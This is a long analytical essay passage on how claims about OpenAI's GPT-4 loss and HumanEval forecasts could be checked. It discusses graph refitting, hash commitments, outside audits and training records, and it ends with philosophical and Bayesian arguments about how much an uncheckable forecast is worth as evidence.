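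The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could distort an earlier part of the curve. Suppose GPT-4 divides a passage of code into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.91, for a total loss of 910. GPT-4o divides the same passage into 970 longer tokens with an average loss of 0.904, for a total of 877. The average loss has fallen by less than 1%, but the total has fallen by almost 4%. The 3% reduction in tokens is invented, but an uncorrected change of this kind could hide real progress between the two models, which would make the period before 2026 look flatter than it was and exaggerate the later acceleration.

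A change of tokenizer wouldn't explain why the loss changed so little between GPT-4o and o3 if both used the newer one. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on base models very similar to GPT-4o's. In that case, the 13 points represent fewer than 13 separate attempts to improve pretraining, and part of the graph is flat only because OpenAI was putting its effort into reinforcement learning. thezvi reads the graph similarly, seeing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and renewed progress from GPT-5.3.

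Plotting by release date can also distort the trend. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. If the company now releases models sooner after pretraining, the newer points are shifted left relative to the older ones, and the fall looks steeper than it would if plotted by the date training ended.

Newer models may also predict the test code better for reasons other than general progress. For example, if OpenAI's models wrote some of the code in the snapshot, later models trained on similar output might predict it unusually well. Microsoft's model reached 0.819 on the same text, well below GPT-4.5's figure, which is some evidence against an explanation specific to OpenAI. This evidence isn't fully independent, because the two companies have close ties and Microsoft had access to the test set.

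Developers can also deliberately change the measured loss. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan argues that a company could alter its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. He was discussing ways around a limit on loss, but a company could also alter training to meet a published forecast. If a model were about to do better or worse than predicted on code, its developer could change the share of code in the remaining training text. An auditor would therefore need a record of changes made during the run as well as the final loss.

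Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte for comparisons between companies. This measure divides the total penalty by the number of bytes of text instead of the number of tokens. Dividing a loss in natural-log units by 0.693 and then by the average number of bytes per token gives bits per byte. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be about 0.33 bits per byte at four bytes per token, and 0.38 at three and a half. Outsiders need OpenAI's average to convert the figure, and they can't calculate that average without the test text.

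Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, propose another way to correct for tokenizers and use it to compare open models. They found that Llama Scout did substantially worse than models that use far fewer parameters per token. Such corrections work when everyone measures the same text. They wouldn't make Anthropic's curve comparable with OpenAI's, because a passage of one company's code may be harder to predict than a passage of the other's data.

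## How the claims could be checked

The losses that companies released in 2026 can't test a forecast that OpenAI made in 2022, but other checks could. Some need only a graph that the developer has already published, while others need access to its models or internal records. Most can test only one or two of the three claims a developer may be making: that it finalized the forecast beforehand, that the forecast was accurate, and that the method is reliable.

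| Check | What the developer must provide | Fixed beforehand? | Accurate? | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting a published graph | Nothing more | No | Partly | Partly |
| Forecasting from public information | Nothing | No | No | Only for public methods |
| Publishing a hash of the forecast | A short string, and later a file | Yes | No | Only if repeated for every run |
| Outside measurement of the loss | Access to the model | No | Yes | Slightly |
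| Confidential inspection | Logs and internal messages | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| Cryptographic training record | Saved models, data and settings | No | Partly | No |

### How outsiders refitted the Chinchilla law

Outsiders can sometimes recover unpublished data from a published graph. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models for their Chinchilla work but didn't publish a table of the results. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI rebuilt part of the dataset from a plot.

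Each dot's position on the plot showed one model's size and training compute, and its colour showed the loss. The team downloaded the PDF and converted the plot to a format that lists every dot's coordinates and colour as text. They used the axis labels to convert the coordinates into sizes and compute, then matched each colour to the plot's colour scale. The scale had 256 colours, so they could read each loss only to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and set aside five that had unusually high losses and very little training text for the model's size.

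They then fitted the equation that Hoffmann and colleagues had used, in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E (irreducible loss) | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |

The differences in E and β were far too large to be due to chance, yet the two laws agree closely on many small models. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, both give a loss of 2.53. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the original constants give 1.92 and the new ones 1.97, a gap of almost 3%.

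Hoffmann and colleagues had also used this equation to estimate that the best model size grows as compute raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. To find out how precise such an estimate could be, Besiroglu and colleagues repeatedly resampled their 240 runs at random, allowing repeats, and refitted the equation each time. This gave an interval about 0.05 wide, some 50 times wider than the published one. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 training runs.

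The original team confirmed that their fitting program had averaged the penalties for missing each run instead of adding them up. The result was so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit. It stopped early again when they calculated the interval, so their estimates barely moved from the starting values and looked very certain. The paper also introduced error by rounding β to 0.28 from the 0.2849 given in comments in its source files. At 100 billion tokens, that difference alone inflates the last term of the equation by about 13%.

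The correction strengthened the paper's main advice. The original constants implied that Chinchilla should have been trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20. The refit gives about 20, in line with their other two methods.

Reading losses from colours might have added too much noise. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) largely removed this objection by using another figure from the original paper, in which a dot's height gives its loss. Sun and Xiao's program recovered data from 115 runs, and their refit gave an interval about 0.045 wide.

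This kind of check can expose a bad fit or false precision, but it can't show when a team settled on its equation. The result also depends on choices made by the people doing the refit. If Besiroglu and colleagues include the five runs they discarded, the estimated floor rises from 1.82 to 1.89, and the loss the law implies for Chinchilla rises from 1.97 to 2.01.

### What OpenAI's graphs could yield

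Nobody seems to have published a similar refit of OpenAI's 2023 loss graph. Some readers have estimated GPT-4's loss by eye from the graph, one at about 1.2 bits per word and another at just over 1.

A more precise reading of the graph looks feasible. The PDF of OpenAI's report contains the graph's axis labels as text, which suggests that OpenAI saved the graph as vector graphics, a format that stores the coordinates of dots and lines instead of a grid of pixels. If so, Sun and Xiao's results suggest that a reader could recover the plotted values with an error of 0.01% to 0.1% of the axis range. The software that drew the graph determines how precisely the file stores positions, but accuracy is usually limited more by how well the reader can line up the axis with its labels.

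OpenAI's loss axis covers 5 bits, so the error would be about 0.005 bits at most. That is 0.4% of GPT-4's loss if the loss was 1.31 bits, as converted from OpenAI's 2026 figure. Readers could then tell whether "high accuracy" meant that the prediction was off by 0.5% or 3%.

They might even recover the constants that OpenAI withheld, because the dotted line is a drawing of the formula L(C) = a × C^b + c. Suppose a reader measures the height of the line at three values of compute, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁴ and 1, and calls the heights L₁, L₂ and L₃. Each step covers a factor of 10,000, so each divides the reducible loss by the same number, r:

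r = (L₁ − L₂) / (L₂ − L₃)

The reducible loss at GPT-4's compute is then a = (L₂ − L₃) / (r − 1), the floor is c = L₃ − a, and the exponent b is −log₁₀(r) / 4.

The invented law from the discussion of loss forecasts, L = 1.0 + 0.2 × C^(−0.15), has a floor of 1.0. Its heights are 4.170, 1.796 and 1.200, which give an r of 3.98, an a of 0.2 and the correct floor. If the reader misreads every height by 0.005, in the worst combination of directions, the calculated floor is still within about 0.014 of the right value. Reading the line is therefore a much better way to recover OpenAI's constants than refitting the dots, where a 1% error in a single small run can move a forecast by several percent.

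Refitting the dots would still show whether the small runs lead to the line that OpenAI drew. A reader could leave out a run, or weight the errors differently, and see how far the forecast for GPT-4 moves. If it hardly moves, OpenAI had little room to adjust the fit after seeing the result, but if it moves a lot, the close match depends on choices that OpenAI hasn't explained. OpenAI has disclosed one large choice, which was to include a floor in its formula. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that, for six of the open Pythia models, leaving out the floor changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two. The positions of the dots would also show whether every small run used less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, as OpenAI said.

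The same method would work for the HumanEval graph, where the gap between a forecast of 61% and a result of 67% would be nearly 20 times the likely error in reading values off it.

A refit can't show whether OpenAI left runs off the graph or when it drew the line. Sun and Xiao's program can confirm that the recovered numbers match the drawing by redrawing them and comparing the two files, but it can't confirm that the original numbers were correct. Sun and Xiao also say that people should review any discrepancy the program finds, and that a discrepancy shouldn't count as an accusation.

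### Forecasting GPT-4 from public information

Outsiders can also make their own forecasts and compare them with the results. In February 2023, about a month before OpenAI released GPT-4, a forecaster posted predictions of its performance online. The forecaster guessed how many chips OpenAI had used and for how long, which gave about 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and assumed 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. The forecaster then calculated a loss of 1.87 from these guesses, using the constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues, and converted it to a score of about 79% on the MMLU test, using a straight line through the losses and scores of earlier models.

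GPT-4 was forecast to score about 80%, and it scored 86.4%. The forecaster called this an error of about 8%. A reader objected that the forecast implied GPT-4 would get about 20% of the questions wrong, when it got only 13.6% wrong, so the forecast had overstated GPT-4's error rate by about half. Both calculations are right, but the second is more informative when scores are near the top of the scale.

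The forecaster then tried to check the predicted loss of 1.87. OpenAI hadn't published GPT-4's loss on a comparable text, so the forecaster estimated it from the 86.4% test score, using the same kind of relationship between loss and score. The result was about 1.85, which is very close to the prediction, but it couldn't confirm the forecast because it was calculated from the test score rather than measured.

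The conversion also made the miss look small, because an error of about 7 points in the score became a difference of about 0.02 in the loss. Switching between estimates of the Chinchilla constants changes the loss by more than that. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, the same guesses about GPT-4 give a loss of 1.93.

The forecaster also read about 1.2 bits per word from OpenAI's graph and converted it to 1.73 nats. One bit is 0.69 nats, so 1.2 bits is about 0.83 nats. Even the corrected figure can't be compared with 1.87, because that number applies to the general text and tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues used, while OpenAI's graph is for code.

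Anyone could see that this forecast came before the release, which was not true of OpenAI's. It also gives some evidence of how much can be predicted from public information. But it didn't test whether OpenAI could predict loss from small runs, and its inputs were rough. A later estimate put GPT-4's training compute at 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about four times the forecaster's figure.

### Publishing a hash

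A developer can prove that it fixed a forecast beforehand, without revealing the forecast, by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file that contains it. A hash is a short string that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string, and with a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to make another file that gives the same string.

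1. Before the large run starts, the developer writes a file containing the predicted loss, the size of miss that it would count as a failure, the formula and a description of the test text.
2. It adds a long random string to the file. Without this, a competitor who guessed the wording could try every plausible loss until one gave the right hash.
3. It calculates the hash and publishes it somewhere it can't later alter or backdate, such as a newspaper or an independent timestamping service.
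4. After training, it publishes the whole file, including the random string, along with the measured loss.
5. Anyone can then calculate the hash of the file and compare it with the one published earlier.

If the hashes match, the developer hasn't changed the forecast, switched to a more favourable test text or widened the range it counts as a success since publishing the first hash. The procedure costs almost nothing. Its main drawback for the developer is that a hash might reveal that a large run is about to start, but the developer could avoid this by publishing one every month, whether or not it has a run planned.

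OpenAI wrote that it had registered its HumanEval predictions before GPT-4 finished training, so it presumably had a record it could have hashed. If it had published the hash at the time, readers in 2023 wouldn't have had to take its word that the predictions came first.

A hash doesn't stop a developer from making many forecasts and revealing only the best. For example, a developer could prepare 21 files predicting losses from 0.80 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, and publish all the hashes. If the loss falls anywhere in that range, one of the forecasts will be within 0.005. To prevent this, the developer could say in advance how many forecasts it is making for each run and commit to revealing all of them by a certain date, so that any left unrevealed would look suspicious.

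The developer could also misreport the result, since the hash fixes only the prediction.

The start date of the run matters too. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the first 20% of real training runs, along with the settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. On loss curves, the best of them made errors about a third as large as those from assuming that the loss would stay where it was. They achieved most of this accuracy from the first tenth of a run. A developer who publishes a hash of its forecast a few weeks into training may therefore have forecast the result well without using its small runs.

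Researchers already use hashes to prevent a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues froze three of their test sets with content hashes before they evaluated any model, which guards against replacing awkward examples after seeing the results. They drew another set from runs that members of the public had uploaded, using a selection rule they had fixed beforehand. But outsiders can confirm the timing only if the hash has a public date. A developer with no need for secrecy can publish the forecast itself, as Marin did for its 535-billion-parameter model.

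### Measuring the loss a second time

To measure a reported loss for themselves, outsiders need the probability that the model assigns to each successive token in a test text, including unlikely tokens. They also need access to the base model, because later training changes these probabilities. AI companies usually give customers neither. A developer could instead run the model on an outsider's text and return only the total loss, but the outsider would have to trust that the developer had run the right model.

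Microsoft has already measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's private test text. To check OpenAI's forecasts, someone would have to measure OpenAI's models instead.

To avoid the drawbacks of both public and private test texts, the second party could collect code written after training ended and publish it once everyone has finished measuring. The developer couldn't have predicted the loss on this code before it was written, but it could have fixed its procedure in advance, including which small models to use and how to fit the curve. It would then measure the saved small models on the new code and calculate the large model's expected loss. Although this prediction would come after the large model was trained, the developer would have little freedom to adjust it.

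Repeating this on several kinds of text would also show whether the method works only on code. OpenAI cautions that GPT-2 and GPT-3's performance at predicting code is a poor guide to their general abilities because of their training data. A forecast could fail on one text and succeed on another if the large model's training data differed from that of the small runs. But several successes with one large model would be only slight evidence that the method will work on the next.

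### Inspecting the logs

An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement could check much more. Developers normally log each run's start time, settings and loss throughout training. The auditor could compare the start of the large run with the date of the forecast, which might be recorded in an internal message or the history of a shared file. The auditor could also count the small runs that the developer trained but left out of the fit, and look for earlier forecasts that failed, which would be the best available evidence on reliability.

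The auditor could also repeat one of the small runs. If the leaked hardware figures for GPT-4 are right, a run with a ten-thousandth of its compute would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips running at a third of their top speed would finish it in less than six hours. If the repeated run ended with about the same loss as the developer reported, the developer probably didn't invent that data point.

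This kind of inspection still depends on what the developer shows the auditor. A company can edit the dates on its own computers or fail to mention a directory of abandoned runs, although faking a history would probably require several employees to cooperate. Poor records are a more ordinary problem. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, every prediction method lost most of its accuracy on public runs with few logged points, and none could reliably identify in advance which runs would fail. An auditor with similarly sparse logs might miss a mid-run change that brought the loss back towards the forecast.

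The public would have to trust the auditor as well, and could learn only what the agreement allowed the auditor to publish. A useful agreement would let the auditor say whether the forecast came before the run, how large the error was and how many other forecasts the developer had made, without revealing the settings.

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both pledged to admit outside evaluators. There is no public sign that either company has given them the small runs, fitted constants or dated forecasts behind a scaling law. That November, Cotra and Denain analysed OpenAI's losses for METR using the figures OpenAI had published, and discussed what further data would help. Nathan Calvin, who has commented on the companies' disclosures, suspects that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic contains that company's losses, though he says he has no private information. Even if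 he is right, the losses of finished models wouldn't be enough to check a forecast. Evaluators may also have received data they can't discuss. If so, they could help the public by saying what kind of data it was.

### Cryptographic training records

Researchers have proposed methods that would rely less on the developer's logs. In proof-of-learning, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data and settings used between them. A verifier picks some of the intervals, retrains the model from the copy at the start of each, and checks that the result is close to the copy at the end. Faking a convincing sequence of copies is supposed to take about as much computation as doing the training.

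Proof-of-training-data has the related aim of showing that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset. The developer publishes hashes of the data, code and saved models, and later lets the verifier inspect the files themselves. The verifier can repeat parts of the training and test whether each saved model does slightly better than expected on the data it had just been trained on, as a model normally would.

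For a scaling forecast, such records could show that the small runs and the large one were real, used the stated amount of compute and followed the same recipe. They would make it much harder for a developer to hide an invented small run or a change to the large model's training data. But a complete record of 20 small runs doesn't rule out another 20 that the developer didn't disclose. It also doesn't show when the developer made the forecast, unless the developer hashes the forecast too.

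Training the same model twice on the same data rarely gives exactly the same results, because chips can add numbers in a different order each time. The verifier therefore has to accept small differences, and researchers have used this tolerance to forge records for some early versions of proof-of-learning. The verifier also needs access to the model and its training data, which developers guard closely, and enough similar hardware to repeat a meaningful part of the run. Repeating a thousandth of GPT-4's training would take the 1,000 chips in the earlier example more than two days.

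These methods still appear to be at the research stage in 2026, and no leading developer seems to have used one to support a forecast. For now, an auditor could get much of the benefit with far less effort by repeating one or two small runs.

### The smallest disclosure that would be enough

A developer could make a claim like OpenAI's auditable without revealing its model's size, design, hardware or training data. Before training started, it would have to publish a single forecast of the loss, or a hash of that forecast. The forecast would have to include a range, so that outsiders could tell if it was wrong, and cover at least one text that they could eventually obtain. After training, someone other than the developer would have to measure the loss on that text.

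This would be enough to test whether the forecast came first and whether it was accurate. To test whether it came from small runs, outsiders would also need the fitting procedure, a table of the compute and loss of every small run the developer considered, and an explanation of any exclusions. The table might fit on a single page, and the developer could keep the total compute secret by giving each run's compute as a fraction of the large run's, as OpenAI did on its graphs.

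The constants should be unrounded. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the rounding in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper changes the predicted loss by 0.8%, four times the error Marin reports for Delphi.

To let outsiders check a forecast of programming scores, the developer would need to list the problems in each group, along with the small models' pass rates and the forecast for every group. OpenAI didn't identify the 23 problems on its graph, though it could easily have done so because HumanEval is already public.

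Competitors could learn something from such a table, but OpenAI has since accepted a similar disadvantage. When it released its models' losses in November 2026, it acknowledged that this would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

To show that its method is reliable, the developer would have to do the same for each large model and report its failures as well as its successes.

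OpenAI can't go back and publish a hash in 2022, but it could still release the small runs, the constants and the results for the other five groups of programming problems. If it has kept GPT-4 and the small models, it could also let someone measure them all on a new text, which would directly test the method's accuracy on GPT-4. But to learn whether OpenAI made its forecasts when it said it did, the public would need either an independent record made at the time, if one exists, or the findings of an auditor who had examined the company's own records.

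## What an uncheckable claim is worth as evidence

OpenAI hasn't released the records that would settle how it forecast GPT-4's performance, so readers have to decide how much to trust its account. OpenAI knows the most about the forecasts, but it also benefits if people believe in them. People often rely on this kind of testimony, such as when a surgeon recommends an operation. Philosophers have asked when that is reasonable, and whether a result counts for more if someone predicted it than if they explained it afterwards.

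### Taking an expert's word

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that it can be rational to believe something without having the evidence for it, provided one has good reason to think someone else has it. One of its examples is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. If people could know only what they had checked themselves, nobody would know what the experiment found.

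Readers can't dismiss OpenAI's claim just because they can't check it. The staff who trained the small models presumably had the evidence for it, and there is good reason to think they were competent.

Hardwig allows that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to experts who have an interest in the outcome, or who won't admit a mistake because it would damage their standing. He thinks bias matters less between fellow experts, who can test each other's arguments, so biased colleagues "will be found out".

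That safeguard is mostly missing here. Researchers at universities and other companies know how to fit a scaling law, but without the data they depend on OpenAI almost as much as a layperson does. Hardwig's main argument for deferring to experts is that untrained people would judge the evidence badly. That argument doesn't apply to these researchers, who could judge the small runs well if OpenAI released the data.

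### Does it matter that the forecast came first?

*State of the field*, by Douglas and Magnus, describes three scientists. The first predicts a result and then tests the prediction. The second sees a result and adjusts a theory to fit it. The third secretly collects the result, adjusts the theory to fit, and then publicly predicts the result as if it were still unknown. Most people feel that the third scientist has exaggerated the evidence as well as lied, which suggests that a prediction is stronger evidence than a later fit. An honest company could fall between the first scientist and the second, for example by making a real forecast early and then adjusting the fit once it knew the result.

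Some philosophers doubt that it matters whether a hypothesis came before or after the result it explains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes John Stuart Mill's view that successful predictions mainly impress the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes argued that people who predict a result often have other grounds for their hypothesis, and that those grounds, not the timing, make it stronger. More recently, Dellsén's *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (2025) argues in favor of fitting a hypothesis to known results.

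Imre Lakatos took nearly the opposite view to Mill's. According to *Science as Successful Prediction*, he held that a theory is acceptable only if it leads to the discovery of novel facts. GPT-4's loss was such a fact if OpenAI didn't know it when it made the forecast. But other philosophers in this tradition add that a prediction is novel only if the best rival theory doesn't also make it. For GPT-4, a rival might be a straight line through the two largest of the small runs, and OpenAI doesn't report how far off that line would have been.

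John Worrall thinks a result's support for a theory depends on whether scientists needed the result to set the theory's adjustable constants. He considers timing irrelevant in itself. The wave theory of light, for example, doesn't specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp. An experiment used to work out the wavelength gives the theory only conditional support, but once the wavelength is set, the theory's correct predictions about other experiments support it fully. In OpenAI's formula, the small runs set a, b and c, and OpenAI states that it excluded GPT-4 from the fit. If those constants were the only things OpenAI could adjust, the match would support the law even if someone had fitted the curve a year later.

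OpenAI chose which runs to include, which text to test on, and whether to give the fitted curve a floor. Douglas and Magnus point out that Worrall's test is hard to apply when outsiders can't see a theory's parameters, and that a genuinely early date can then substitute for the test. Publishing the small runs and publishing a dated forecast are therefore partly interchangeable. If readers had all the runs, they could check whether the forecast depended on hindsight, and the date would matter much less.

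Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that fitting a formula after the result is known is a poor method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means matching the noise in the data as well as the pattern. A formula with three constants can't overfit much if the developer fits it to many runs. The bigger danger for GPT-4 is that someone chose between several reasonable fits after seeing the result. A rule fixed in advance for choosing the fit would have prevented that, but OpenAI doesn't mention one.

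### Could the forecast have failed?

Deborah Mayo (2024), a philosopher of statistics, holds that there is evidence for a claim C only to the extent that it has passed "a test that would probably have found C flawed, just if it is". She calls such a test severe. In her view, a claim can pass a severe test even if it was made after seeing the data. For example, someone might average a class's exam scores and then announce the average, which could hardly have fitted the scores if it were false.

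OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4's loss with its forecast was a fairly severe test for large errors, provided OpenAI had fixed the forecast beforehand. A badly wrong curve would probably have missed by an obvious margin at 10,000 times the compute. But publishing the result did not test the forecast, because if it had missed, OpenAI could have left two pages out of the report and nobody outside would have known.

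The comparison was much less able to reveal small errors. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published scaling laws and finds that nearly all of them have an exponent of about 0.05 when fitted without a floor. A forecaster who knew only this could predict the loss at 10,000 times the compute by multiplying the loss of one small run by 0.63. If the right exponent were 0.045 or 0.055, the forecast would be off by about 5%. At a loss of 1.31 bits, that error would span about a 75th of the height of OpenAI's graph. The pattern may not hold for OpenAI's code, but a close-looking match on the graph doesn't prove that OpenAI's method was much better than a rule of thumb.

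The same paper shows that at least one team has refitted the loss graph, using automatic circle detection to recover the points. The researchers did this to compare exponents, not to test the forecast, and they repeat OpenAI's statement that the forecast was accurate.

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue that experiments could refute the claim that loss falls as a power of compute, but not the claim that new abilities emerge as loss falls, because supporters of the second claim don't say which abilities will appear or when. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast was falsifiable because it predicted a measurable score on specific problems. But a forecast can be falsifiable without being auditable. OpenAI could have discovered that its forecasts were wrong, but the public had no way to do so.

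### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a reliable forecasting method hits its target 90% of the time and an unreliable one 40% of the time. These figures are invented, but a poor method could plausibly succeed 40% of the time when the curve is flat and the developer decides what counts as a hit. A reader who starts 50% confident that the method is reliable has odds of 1 to 1. One hit multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, which raises the reader's confidence to 69%.

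The table shows how this changes with what the developer reports. The forecasts are independent of each other, and the developer reports honestly.

| Report | Odds multiplied by | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One forecast, named in advance, was a hit | 2.25 | 69% |
| The better of two was a hit | 1.55 | 61% |
| The best of six was a hit | 1.05 | 51% |
| Five of six were hits | 9.6 | 91% |
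| All six were hits | 130 | 99% |

The best of six predictions is almost worthless as evidence because the unreliable method would hit at least one of six targets about 95% of the time.

Mayo (2025) argues that calculations like this one, called Bayes factor tests, are insensitive to selection effects. Her criticism applies to anyone who gives a published hit the full 2.25 without asking how the developer chose which forecast to publish. The table avoids this problem by treating the developer's report, rather than the forecast, as the evidence, but this works only if readers know how many forecasts there were. Mayo also objects that the two hypotheses may not cover every possibility. For example, a method might be reliable for code but not for prose, or only when engineers correct the run along the way.

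OpenAI's HumanEval forecasts don't clearly match any row of the table. OpenAI graphed one of the six groups of problems and wrote that the others did "almost as well", with the easiest group as the main exception. Taken at face value, that is five hits and one miss, which would multiply the odds by 9.6. But a stricter reader might count some of the "almost as well" results as misses, and the easiest group could count as a hit because GPT-4 missed the forecast by only a point or two. Without the figures, readers can't choose between these counts.

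The forecasts also weren't independent, because they came from the same small models and formula and concerned the same large model. If the five hits had to succeed or fail together, they would count as only one. Combined with a separate miss, they would multiply the odds by 0.375, lowering the reader's confidence from 50% to 27%. With six hits and no miss, even a 50% chance that the forecasts had to succeed or fail together, rather than independently, would reduce the multiplier from 130 to about 3.5.

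A developer also gains less from picking its best result when its forecasts are dependent, because forecasts that succeed or fail together don't give it many separate chances. Under the same half-and-half assumption, the best of six multiplies the odds by 1.4 instead of 1.05. Similarly, if OpenAI tried several curves on the same small runs for its loss forecast, it had fewer chances of a lucky match than the number of curves suggests, though curves with different floors can give very different forecasts.

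OpenAI's reason for graphing the third-easiest group was that it could measure several small models' pass rates accurately, which doesn't depend on GPT-4's result. If OpenAI chose the group for that reason before seeing the result, the graph warrants the full multiplier of 2.25. The remarks about the other groups probably add a little, so a multiplier between 2 and 4 seems fair for an honest report. That would raise a reader's confidence from 50% to between 67% and 80%.

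### Allowing for a false report

A developer may also report a success that didn't happen, either by lying or by mistake. For example, someone might write in good faith that a forecast used no partial results, without knowing that a colleague had looked at the early loss before choosing the curve. The next table gives the multipliers if there is some chance the developer would publish a favourable account whatever the results.

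| Chance of a favourable report regardless | One hit | Six hits out of six | Most that any report could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 130 | No limit |
| 1% | 2.2 | 38 | 100 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 10 | 20 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5 |

The last column is 1 divided by the chance of a false report. Suppose a company describes a record so good that an unreliable method could never have produced it. If the company's method is unreliable, the description must be false. Say a company with an unreliable method has a 10% chance of publishing such a description anyway. The report is then at most ten times as likely from a company with a reliable method, so it can't raise a reader's confidence that the method is reliable from 50% to more than 91%.

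A small chance of misreporting removes most of a spectacular claim's value as evidence, though it barely affects a modest claim. To overcome this limit, OpenAI would have needed evidence that didn't depend on its own word, such as an outside measurement or a published hash of the forecast, rather than more successes described in the same report.

### Reasons to trust OpenAI more, or less

OpenAI's admission that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems makes it less likely that the company made up its results, since a company determined to report success could have left it out. The admission did OpenAI little harm, though, because the company gave no figure and few readers worry about the easiest problems.

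OpenAI also described its method fairly specifically, giving the equations, the minimum extrapolation factors and the rule for grouping problems. An insider, or anyone who obtained the data, could contradict any of these details more easily than a claim as vague as "high accuracy".

OpenAI had staked a great deal of money on GPT-4, so it had a strong reason to want good forecasts for its own use. It wrote that building systems that scale predictably was a large focus of the project. But the money at stake is a weaker reason to trust the published claim. OpenAI made the loss forecast after the run had started, so it didn't risk the money on that number, and a company that wants an accurate forecast may still not want to publish the forecast's errors.

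Several people who worked on GPT-4 have since joined or founded competing companies, and none seems to have publicly disputed the forecasts. Their silence is weak evidence for the developer's account, because only a few of them would know how the forecasts were made, and they may have signed confidentiality agreements. If there was a 20% chance that one of them would have exposed a false account by now, their silence multiplies the odds that the account is true by only 1.25.

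Legal liability can make a company's statements more trustworthy. Section 11 of the US Securities Act lets investors sue over false or misleading statements in the document that a company files before selling shares to the public. But liability can also discourage disclosure. After Anthropic went public in 2026, thezvi suggested that Section 11 might make it risky for the company to release its losses, because investors could ask why the filing had left them out. Section 11 did not apply to the GPT-4 report, because OpenAI was a private company at the time and the report was not such a filing. Ordinary fraud law applied when OpenAI raised money, but an investor would struggle to sue over a phrase as vague as "high accuracy".

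However, OpenAI had a clear commercial reason to look good at forecasting. If a company can predict what a larger model will achieve, investors have more reason to pay for one, and customers have more reason to wait for it. Hardwig thinks this kind of interest entitles people to withhold deference, although it doesn't show that OpenAI misreported anything.

OpenAI planned to register predictions for later models, but the public has seen none, which is also evidence against a good forecasting record. If a company with a good record had a 50% chance of publishing at least some of its later forecasts, and a company with a poor record had a 20% chance, publishing none would multiply the odds of a good record by 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. The odds don't fall further because companies can have other reasons for secrecy.

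Other developers may have made forecasts that failed and never mentioned them, so OpenAI's success could have been luck. Douglas and Magnus describe a similar case in which someone correctly predicts a series of coin tosses. The feat seems much less impressive if a huge crowd was trying, since one of them was likely to succeed by luck. But open projects have shown that careful teams can predict loss, while nobody knows of a way to predict coin tosses, so luck isn't the most likely explanation for OpenAI's success.

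### Believing OpenAI or suspending judgement

OpenAI was well placed to do what it claimed. Its researchers had published much of the work on scaling laws in 2020, the company needed the forecasts, and open projects later achieved similar results with shorter extrapolations. Some of the details OpenAI reported are also less flattering than a dishonest author would probably have chosen. For instance, it did not date all of its forecasts before the start of training, although no outsider could have disputed those dates.

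Readers can reasonably suspend judgement without suspecting the company of lying. An honest company could have written the same sentences about a single curve that it committed to in the first week and that was off by 0.3%, or about the best of ten curves, which was off by 3%. Readers who believe every word of the report still don't know which happened. They have little reason to guess unless they have to make a decision that depends on the answer.

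It is reasonable to believe what OpenAI wrote while suspending judgement about the stronger claims that people might read into it.

OpenAI probably fixed its forecasts before it knew the results, and a confidence of 80% to 90% seems reasonable. The evidence is almost entirely OpenAI's word, but a false account would have required either cooperation among several people or a serious mistake about dates. That confidence shouldn't extend to the claims that the published lines were the only ones OpenAI drew or that nobody adjusted them later, because OpenAI's report doesn't make either claim clearly enough to accept or reject.

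The claim of accuracy is the best supported, because it rests on graphs as well as OpenAI's word. Unless OpenAI falsified them, the graphs show that its forecasts for the loss and the 23 programming problems weren't far off. Readers can reasonably believe that the loss forecast was within a few percent, but not that it was within a fraction of one percent. For the other five groups of problems, they can accept that most of the forecasts weren't badly wrong, but they don't have enough evidence to conclude anything more.

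OpenAI hasn't established that its method is reliable. Douglas and Magnus cite Bode's Law as a warning. This eighteenth-century formula for the planets' distances from the sun correctly predicted the distance of Uranus and the location of the asteroid belt, but it was far off for Neptune. Nobody had a theory of why the formula worked, so nobody could say where it would fail. Scaling laws rest on much more data, but they too mainly summarize past results.

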